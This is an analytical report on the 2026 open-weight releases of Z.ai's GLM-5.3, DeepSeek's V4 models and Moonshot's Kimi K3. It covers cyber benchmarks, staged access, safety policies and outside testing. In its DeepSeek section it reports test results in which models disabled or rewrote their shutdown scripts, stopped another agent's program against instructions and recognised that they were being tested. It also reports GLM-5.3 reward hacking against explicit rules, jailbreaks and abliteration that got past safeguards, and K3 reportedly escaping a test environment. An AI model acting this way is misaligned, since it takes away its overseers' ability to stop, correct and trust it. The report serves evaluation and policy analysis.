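UK AISI tested the same model in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts allowed at each. As in CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, and this held from the easiest tasks to the hardest. AISI also used a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The simulated network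 had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

A full attempt on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

### The announcement of GLM-5.3

Two months later, Z.ai led with the kind of result it had previously left out. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of text. The card reports scores on three cyber tests and explains the methods.

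| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attacks built in six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen attribute the Fable 5 scores to Mythos 5, a version of the same model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic offers to vetted organisations. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that Z.ai adjusted the six hours for the speed at which each model produces text, so they aren't clock time, and that it took some competitors' scores from other sources. Still, CAISI's score of 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is close to Z.ai's own 24.4, which is a reason to trust the company's figures.

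The marginal risk differs greatly between the first two rows. Kimi K3 was already good at finding flaws, so GLM-5.3 added little risk there, but it scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 at building attacks. Closed models scored higher still, but people can use them only under their developers' controls.

Z.ai called the capability "emergent", which is only partly right. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concludes that Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them. The speed may have surprised the company, but a lab that rewards a model for hacking tasks has reason to test for this capability from the start.

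Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in two months through post-training alone. Because GLM-5.2's weights were public, anyone else with the computing power, training tasks and expertise could in principle have done the same. CAISI's July scores described the model as released, so they understated what people could achieve by training it further. Tests of open weights generally have this problem, because a test on release day can't cover training that others do later.

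### Access in steps

Z.ai planned to widen access gradually, starting with selected launch partners. Baptista and Chen report that it meant to expand this group "through a consistent and responsible process". Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai planned to release the weights publicly in about two weeks, once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards.

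Z.ai's safeguards included one system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training to make the model reject malicious tasks. The company said these would separate attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching or authorised security testing. It worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, on adversarial testing and the search for real flaws, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

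Z.ai delayed only the release of the weights. During those two weeks it was already selling GLM-5.3 through its coding subscriptions, at $18 to $168 a month, and through its API, which lets other software connect to the model. People outside the partner group could use GLM-5.3, though on Z.ai's servers and under whatever filters the company ran there.

On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a public ledger of the 2,436 vulnerabilities its models had found, a figure it later cited in its accounts. The flaws were in 269 software projects, including the Linux kernel and VMware and Apache products, Axios reports. Such a ledger is more informative than a benchmark score if people have confirmed the entries, because most of what an automated search finds is worthless. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the CyberGym paper, whose researchers sorted through 759 crashes by hand and confirmed nine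 new vulnerabilities, about one in 84. According to the launch coverage, Z.ai's partners had verified the 2,436 flaws in its ledger.

### The weights and their licence

The weights had been on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, since 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The Italian company noze gives 25 August, which may be the day Z.ai created the page. Either way, Z.ai kept to its timetable. Users didn't have to register to download the weights. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* shows 442,064 downloads. The trusted-access programme continued to matter only to people who used Z.ai's own service.

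GLM-5.3 has its own licence instead of the MIT licence. It allows everything the MIT licence does, except that a company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $10 billion over twelve months, must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

As a safety measure, the clause targets the wrong users. It binds a few large cloud companies, which have lawyers and security teams and can ban customers, but does nothing about a criminal with a rented server. It may make more sense commercially, because Z.ai sets the terms of the review and can use it to bargain when a large cloud company wants to host the model. Neither noze nor KIberblick thinks the clause matters to ordinary companies.

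Hardware limits who can run the model, though less than its full size of 1,508 gigabytes suggests. KIberblick lists compressed versions starting at 217 gigabytes and says a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load one of 467 gigabytes. It argues that attackers gain less than the headlines imply, because anyone who can afford such a machine could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. The price comparison is right, but it leaves out the monitoring that comes with the commercial model.

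Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence. By 2 September it had 441,348 downloads, compared with 94,403 for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's published cyber scores are for GLM-5.3 and don't establish how capable Flash is. The staged release of GLM-5.3 is less useful if the more widely downloaded Flash has the same cyber capability.

### Tests after the release

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September, 20 days after Z.ai released the weights. It judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

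*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 29 September 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), compared with 56 (14 per cent) for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a gap of six, so the two models were about equal on this test. The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against safeguarded Claude models.

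Anthropic sells a closed model that costs far more than Z.ai's, and it had restricted Mythos Preview because it considered wide access dangerous. A report that a cheap open rival is dangerous helps Anthropic's business and supports its earlier decision. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a similar interest when he warned on 17 August that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The capability finding doesn't depend on Anthropic's word, because Z.ai's own score on ExploitBench was 54.4 per cent, close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although the two set-ups differed. The comparison of safeguards has less independent support, and Anthropic was comparing a rival's model with its own.

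Irregular, an AI security firm, tested GLM-5.3's public weights on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Irregular had seen no better result from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios weren't identical.

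Irregular also examined how the model searched open-source code for flaws that the testers had planted. Code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. The test's rules allowed this, and closed models do it too, but it means scores on well-known software can overstate how well a model would do with code it has never seen. The same may apply to CyberGym, which uses known flaws.

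In a further test, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to get the right answer. They called this reward hacking, which means getting the result graders want by breaking the rules of the task. It differs from misuse because it affects honest users who give the model a task and set limits on how to do it. DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.ai had studied reward hacking during training and tried to prevent it, evidently without complete success.

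In a second government test on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores, which rose by a factor of 2.2.

Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. At launch, it had acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. It defended the release by arguing that a few providers of closed models shouldn't decide who gets advanced tools for cyber-defence.

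### The benefit to defenders

The best example in Z.ai's favour predates GLM-5.3. In July, Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by an out-of-control OpenAI agent. Axios reports that it chose the Chinese model after guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests. KIberblick describes a similar case in August, when an open-source maintainer couldn't get a commercial model to analyse a flaw in their own software.

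CAISI had counted GLM-5.2's compliance with requests for help with attack code as a weakness in its safeguards, but Hugging Face needed that help during the break-in. A filter usually can't determine who is making a request or why, so a stricter model will refuse more criminals but also more victims.

Vetted access can solve part of this. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and a company such as Hugging Face could in theory register in advance. But a small open-source team may never get vetted access, and the victim of a break-in may not want to send its records to another company. UK AISI lists private hosting, with no data going back to the developer, as one of the benefits of open weights.

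Z.ai aimed part of its launch at these users. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai offered to audit selected open-source projects and released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. Z.ai could run both services on its own servers without making the weights public. The case for publishing the weights rests on defenders who need privacy, independence from a supplier or freedom from its filters.

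### Two readings of the delay

Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. He took it as a sign that Chinese labs were getting better at managing the risks of open models. Z.ai's conduct gives this view some support, since the company published scores that made its model look dangerous, brought in outside testers and gave a reason for waiting. A Chinese lab that later publishes a similar model without a pause will be compared with Z.ai.

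On a less generous reading, the delay changed very little. DeepLearning.AI contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of attacks. KIberblick thinks outsiders can't judge what Z.ai achieved in the two weeks. The model card contains no results for the safeguards before or after the extra work, so readers can't measure the improvement. When Irregular tested the released weights, the model refused nothing, which suggests that the downloadable version has little of the hardening.

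On the risk of misuse, the second reading fits the evidence better. Wagner's point is about what labs will feel obliged to do next, and one case isn't enough to confirm or refute it.

The delay is also weaker evidence against catch-up pressure than it first appears, because Z.ai gave up little revenue by waiting. It kept selling the model, and for two weeks no other company could host the weights and undercut it. Claiming that a model is almost too capable to release is also good publicity. Z.ai's shares fell 3.6 per cent on the day, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, but the stock had risen more than 2,000 per cent since January, and one day's trading is little evidence of what caution cost. Even so, safety may well have been the reason for the delay.

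### What two weeks can achieve

Two weeks is long enough for a lab to run its own tests and for partners to scan their most important software and fix the worst flaws, but it's too short for most repairs. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and users then have to install the update. Z.ai's delay added two weeks to the warning defenders already had from Anthropic, which announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3.

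The delay helps less with safeguards, because better filters and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service, and someone can remove refusal training from a downloaded copy. Once one person shares an altered copy, others can use it without having the skill to make their own. If someone discovers a weakness later, Z.ai can't fix it in copies that people have already downloaded.

Better defences are needed whether or not labs hold models back, but preparing them takes time, and a lab that withholds weights for several months gives defenders some of that time. Some commentators nevertheless conclude that holding models back is pointless. Lawfare published an argument that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk.

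A delay is most valuable when it lets a lab decide whether to publish at all, because publication is the one choice it can't reverse. The assessment results must arrive before the release and be able to change the decision. Z.ai announced a release date before it had finished its assessments, which suggests that it expected to publish. Two weeks was also too short for a thorough outside test. CAISI had needed 22 days to test GLM-5.2, and a test of the same length that began on 14 August would have ended on 5 September, eight days after the weights were released.

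## DeepSeek: little disclosure, and testing by outsiders

DeepSeek became the best-known Chinese AI developer in January 2025, when it published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Unlike Z.ai, which announced GLM-5.3 with a warning and worrying scores, DeepSeek released R1 and most of its later models without any safety results, so much of what the public knows about their risks comes from outsiders. That may have started to change in November 2026, when an assessment DeepSeek had paid for came out. On 3 December DeepSeek published a safety framework, but by the next day it had disappeared from the company's website.

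### From V3 to the R1 paper

DeepSeek's technical report for V3, a general model released in December 2024, includes scores for how well V3 judges other models' answers, including on safety. The safety scores measure whether V3 can recognise an unsafe answer, which is a poor guide to whether it gives one. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, DeepSeek published no safety results when it later launched R1, V3.1 and the V4 family.

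DeepSeek published R1's results in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model's weights, in the peer-reviewed *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to *Nature*'s news coverage, the team added details about safety in response to the reviewers' comments.

DeepSeek describes two layers of protection in the paper. During training, it used a reward model, a second model that scores answers, built from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Its own service also had a filter, in which a keyword list flagged conversations that might be risky and V3 checked each one against written rules to decide whether to withdraw the answer.

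The team tested R1 with and without this filter on six public sets of questions, on topics such as social bias, harmful requests and needless refusals. It also wrote 1,120 questions, ran a test in 50 languages and tried a large set of jailbreaks. Without the filter, R1 did about as well as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a level of safety DeepSeek called moderate. With the filter, it came close to the best models in the comparison. R1 did badly on one public set, HarmBench, largely because it reproduced copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

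The R1 paper acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability made such plans more workable. It also warned that anyone could weaken the model's refusals by training it further, and advised companies that host the weights to add their own filter.

All these tests measure whether a model gives answers that look harmful. DeepSeek published no dangerous-capability evaluation, so readers couldn't tell whether R1's answers would actually help an amateur build a weapon or carry out a break-in. By the time the paper appeared, DeepSeek had released V3.1.

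### The American evaluation of 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek about two weeks after the *Nature* paper. It compared R1, a May 2025 update of R1, and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, the updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the updated R1 were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

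The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the report as proof of American dominance, so the comparison deserves a close look. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, without the filter that had made a large difference in DeepSeek's tests, but it tested most of the American models through their developers' services. However, DeepSeek had also found that jailbreaks worked well on R1 when the filter was off. The weakness was probably real, since two organisations with opposite interests both found it.

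The problem with DeepSeek's reports has been the tests they omit. Its published capability scores have held up better. When CAISI tested V4 in 2026, it reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to rule out errors in its own test set-up.

### Fangcun's tests of V4.1 Flash

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published the first detailed public look at how a recent DeepSeek model behaves as an agent. It ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, named after its release date of 17 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface and received no money, free computing or special access from the company. The model mattered because, in the week after its release, it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform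 that gives developers access to many models.

Fangcun tested whether the model would exceed a user's instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. It did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios that involved blackmail or access to dangerous tools. According to the Ukrainian news article *Недоліки відкритості. Дослідники виявили проблеми з безпекою нової моделі DeepSeek* (InternetUA, 2026), the model also hid its actions from the researchers less often and responded better to people in psychological distress.

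The model did worst on tasks where obeying a rule or warning would have kept it from finishing the job. It disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests when Fangcun warned it that a shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 per cent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

That gap is encouraging for a company that uses the model, because adding one sentence to the instructions removes most of the problem. But the company has to think to add it, and the model doesn't always follow a plain instruction. In a separate long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, even though the testers had told it not to interfere with that program.

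Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. It also sometimes mistook realistic tasks for tests. Fangcun found no direct evidence that this had caused harm, but thought a more powerful model might one day mistake a real situation for a test.

The report's dates also leave some doubt about which version Fangcun tested. Testing ran from 4 to 25 October, and 13 of those 22 days came before DeepSeek released the October version. Fangcun may have spent them on the older V4 models that it used for comparison. But it could also have tested the original V4.1 Flash, which was available by 10 September, when Vals AI (2026), a benchmarking company, published scores for it. If some of the 34 evaluations ran on that version, the results mix two models. The nine days after the release would be enough for a set of automated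 tests, so the dates don't discredit the findings, but Fangcun should state which version each result belongs to. This is especially important because Fangcun itself recommends testing interim updates as carefully as new models, given that small changes can alter behaviour a good deal.

Fangcun's results describe the model as DeepSeek serves it. InternetUA reports that the American start-up Abliteration AI published a copy with weakened restrictions on 24 October, a week after the model's release. Abliteration alters a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. The people most likely to misuse the model can use that copy instead.

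### An assessment that DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment from Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy where Gabriel Wagner works. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the 13 August version of the larger model, V4 Pro, and compares it with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia still had a reason to please a client that might hire it again, but judging by the results, it doesn't seem to have held back.

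This assessment includes dangerous-capability evaluations, which the R1 paper lacked. Concordia found V4 Pro less capable than the best open-weight model in all five areas it tested.

- **Cyberattacks:** V4 Pro can help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- **Biology:** It beats human baselines on some tests and may make it easier to fix failed laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences.
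- **Chemistry:** It knows a lot, but falls short of the strongest models in difficult reasoning and in knowledge of hazardous compounds.
- **Manipulation:** Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It also avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often than before, though still less than the other models do.
- **Loss of control:** It has little ability to copy or improve itself, or to act in secret over a long period.

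Concordia's most awkward result came from its shutdown test, which placed the model in a working environment with a script that would switch it off when its task was done. V4 Pro rewrote the script in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails (the safeguards that a service adds around a model) and in 12 per cent with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one run the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working. The model showed signs of knowing that it was in a test in 80 per cent of the unguarded runs, so Concordia treats the result as an early warning and not as a forecast of everyday behaviour. The 40 per cent rate is close to the 39 per cent that Fangcun found, but the models and tests differed, so the match may be a coincidence.

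Guardrails also made a large difference to misuse. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, the model lost about 40 to 65 of 100 safety points, depending on the risk area. The guardrails restored 18 to 47 of those points and helped most in biology. According to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026), FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

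Most spending on DeepSeek's models goes to other hosting companies, which may add weaker filters or none, so the figures measured without safeguards are the relevant ones for many users.

Concordia published its findings on 25 November, 104 days after DeepSeek released the model. The findings could inform users and shape the next version, but they came too late to affect the release. Stan reports that Tencent, a much richer Chinese company, had Fangcun and another safety firm test its Hy4 model before release.

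### The December policy

Eight days after Concordia's assessment, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing what it calls systemic risks. Cheng Qian's (程茜) Chinese article *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, staff ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. They then place the model in one of three tiers.

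| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Comparison with red lines, extra safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless the comparison shows a documented margin of safety below the red lines |

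TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek classifies each risk area separately, so a high place in a general ranking doesn't by itself move a model up a tier. A model approved for DeepSeek's own website and API needs separate approval before its weights can be released, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If staff plan to publish a model, they must also test it without the service's guardrails. This directly addresses the weakness that DeepSeek, CAISI and Concordia had all found.

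The tiers put the idea of marginal risk into practice and share its main flaw. They compare a model with the strongest open model, so another lab's release can change the model's tier. Suppose DeepSeek had used ExploitBench to measure cyber risk in August 2026 and had a model that scored 45 per cent. On 27 August the best open model in Z.ai's comparison was Kimi K3, at 32.2 per cent, so DeepSeek's model would have been in L2 and needed the committee's approval. A day later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which had scored 54.4 per cent, and DeepSeek's model would have dropped to L1.

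If every lab used this rule, each release would make the next one easier to approve. The red lines partly solve this, because they come from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and don't depend on what rivals have released, but DeepSeek applies them only from L2 upwards. DeepSeek also requires staff to record a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. These records could reveal the problem, but Cheng gives no rule for how a high cumulative figure would change a decision.

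Based on Concordia's findings, V4 Pro would have been in L1 in every area. The new policy would therefore have allowed DeepSeek to publish the model's weights after an ordinary assessment, despite the shutdown results and the weak resistance to jailbreaks. The strictest tier applies only when a model reaches the closed frontier, and CAISI put V4 eight months behind it.

The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, according to Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). DeepSeek keeps the record of the safety margin internally, but it promises in the policy to provide a model card with every release, including a summary of the test results and the reasons for the decision. If DeepSeek keeps that promise, it will stop launching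 models with no safety results.

It is uncertain whether DeepSeek intends to. On 4 December the news site Guancha (观察者网) noticed that the policy was gone from DeepSeek's website, and worked from copies that users had saved. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (Guancha, 2026) gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting the text, or it may have disliked the attention, since many developers took the policy as a sign that it would stop publishing weights. The policy was public for about a day, so it is weak evidence of how the company will behave.

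### What Chinese rules require

DeepSeek must satisfy regulators before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies whose services could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, sets out the tests. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones.

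The 31 risks concern content such as political subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and false information. These are serious tests with pass marks, which American law doesn't impose on chatbots, but a model could pass them without anyone checking whether it can break into a network or help with a pathogen.

China has added another registration for models that leave the country. On 22 October 2026, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Days earlier, Beijing had proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, which would apply when a company transfers the technology itself but not when it offers access through websites and programming interfaces.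 The state would gain a say over open weights, but its aim here is to control the technology, and registration isn't evidence that anyone has tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

The government's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to covering those capabilities. A national standards committee published the first version in 2024 and version 3.0 in September 2026. Version 2.0 had already listed loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks developers should manage. The framework is guidance, so DeepSeek can skip a test without breaking the law.

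In December 2024 DeepSeek also signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, along with 16 other companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai (then known as Zhipu). The signatories promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models in tests before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models' limits and study the risks of frontier systems. The promised tests could cover dangerous capabilities, but the commitments set no thresholds and don't oblige companies to publish their results.

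The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that helps run the alliance, also tests models. It has published some results without naming the models. Anonymous results show how the industry is doing as a whole, and developers may cooperate more readily if they don't fear embarrassment. But customers can't use them to avoid a weak model, and its developer's reputation doesn't suffer.

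### Reliance on others or private testing

One explanation for this record is that DeepSeek does what regulators demand and leaves the rest to outsiders. That would be consistent with both the R1 results, which appeared after reviewers had asked for more on safety, and the long series of launches without results, which no Chinese rule required the company to publish.

The other explanation is that DeepSeek tests its models in private. The *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and cyberattacks, but did not publish the results. The R1 paper supports this indirectly. DeepSeek ran more than a thousand safety questions of its own and a test in 50 languages, so it must have staff and tools for safety testing. Fangcun and Concordia also found DeepSeek's newer models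 safer than its older ones, which suggests that someone at the company works on safety.

That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the blackmail and shutdown scenarios resemble well-known public tests, and Concordia found that V4 Pro often recognised such tests. Some of the improvement may come from the model having learned to recognise tests.

DeepSeek almost certainly tests for content that Chinese law restricts, and it probably does some testing for dangerous capabilities. It seems more likely to have withheld the results because publishing bad news gained it nothing and no rule required it than because of the cost. Adding existing results to a technical report costs very little, and the company could afford to hire Concordia. Its private tests may have improved its models, but outsiders cannot tell whether a result has ever changed a release. Wagner knew of no public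 delay for safety before Z.ai's in August 2026, so DeepSeek had apparently not announced one by then.

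## Moonshot: releasing Kimi K3 under chip limits and scrutiny

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is one of the largest open-weight models to date. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes awe among developers and alarm in Washington. Within a month of the launch, British and American government testers had examined the model, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips, and a security firm had reported that K3 got out of a test environment. In October Moonshot launched an improved version, K3.1 Pro, and explained how it had reduced the model's hacking ability.

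### Two launches

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), contains 35 rows of benchmark scores for coding, office work, reasoning and vision, but none for safety. Moonshot did acknowledge one weakness that matters for safety. Because it had trained K3 to work on long, difficult tasks, the model might "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions were unclear. Moonshot advised anyone who needed to limit the model's behavior to state those limits explicitly in the model's instructions.

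Moonshot first offered K3 through its own apps and API, then published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It did the same with K3.1 Pro, launching it on 23 October and publishing the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. Moonshot said it held back K3's weights to settle technical details with hosting companies and open-source developers. Z.ai delayed the GLM-5.3 weights by 14 days for safety reasons. A lab that already waits for other companies' software to be ready could therefore test its model during that period and lose very little time.

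The government testers UK AISI and CAISI published joint test results for K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. CAISI had published its GLM-5.2 results 22 days after that model's release. The K3 results could in principle have changed Moonshot's plans, but the company released the weights on the planned date.

### Government tests of K3

K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June, but well behind the leading American models. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious result the test measures. The best models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

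The most worrying result, which the average does not show, is that K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, but if it is one in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

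Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* helps explain how K3 could fall short on ExploitBench and still get through a network. Irregular found the model particularly good at adapting publicly known techniques and at turning partial access into a complete attack. These skills are often enough against weakly defended networks.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The weights weren't yet public, so the testers presumably used a hosted version, and the result can't be explained by the removal of safety training from a downloaded copy.

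Moonshot can train a model to avoid topics when it has a reason to. CAISI found that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was about as censored in Chinese as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This fits the prediction that labs do what a rule requires and not much else. But political topics are easier to recognise than malicious coding requests, so the comparison doesn't prove that Moonshot could have blocked the hacking as easily.

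The joint assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber capability. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) covered a wider range of risks, including misalignment, persuasion and dangerous knowledge. It compared K3 on Moonshot's service, where reasoning and a filter were on, to the published weights on another company's servers, where both were off. This is closer to how people really use open models, but the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect because reasoning was also turned off.

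### Less hacking data in K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more post-training, and noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That is too generous, since someone had to include the security tasks, although they may have intended them for defence.

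Before the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect on its own test, in which a model gets three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Maier and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, give these scores:

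| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data left in | 90.5% |

Removing the data raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but undid only a sixth of the improvement since K3. Most of a model's ability to exploit flaws evidently comes from general coding skill, which Moonshot wasn't going to remove from a model it sells to programmers.

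The cut looks more worthwhile when judged by marginal risk. Anyone could already download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. With the security data left in, K3.1 Pro would have beaten that model on this test and become a better tool for attackers than any other open model in the comparison. The version Moonshot released scored slightly lower than V4.1-Flash, though a gap of 4.7 points on one company's test is small.

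Moonshot uses a looser standard. It aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier says the company justified the release on the grounds that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard leaves out the filters and account monitoring on those closed models.

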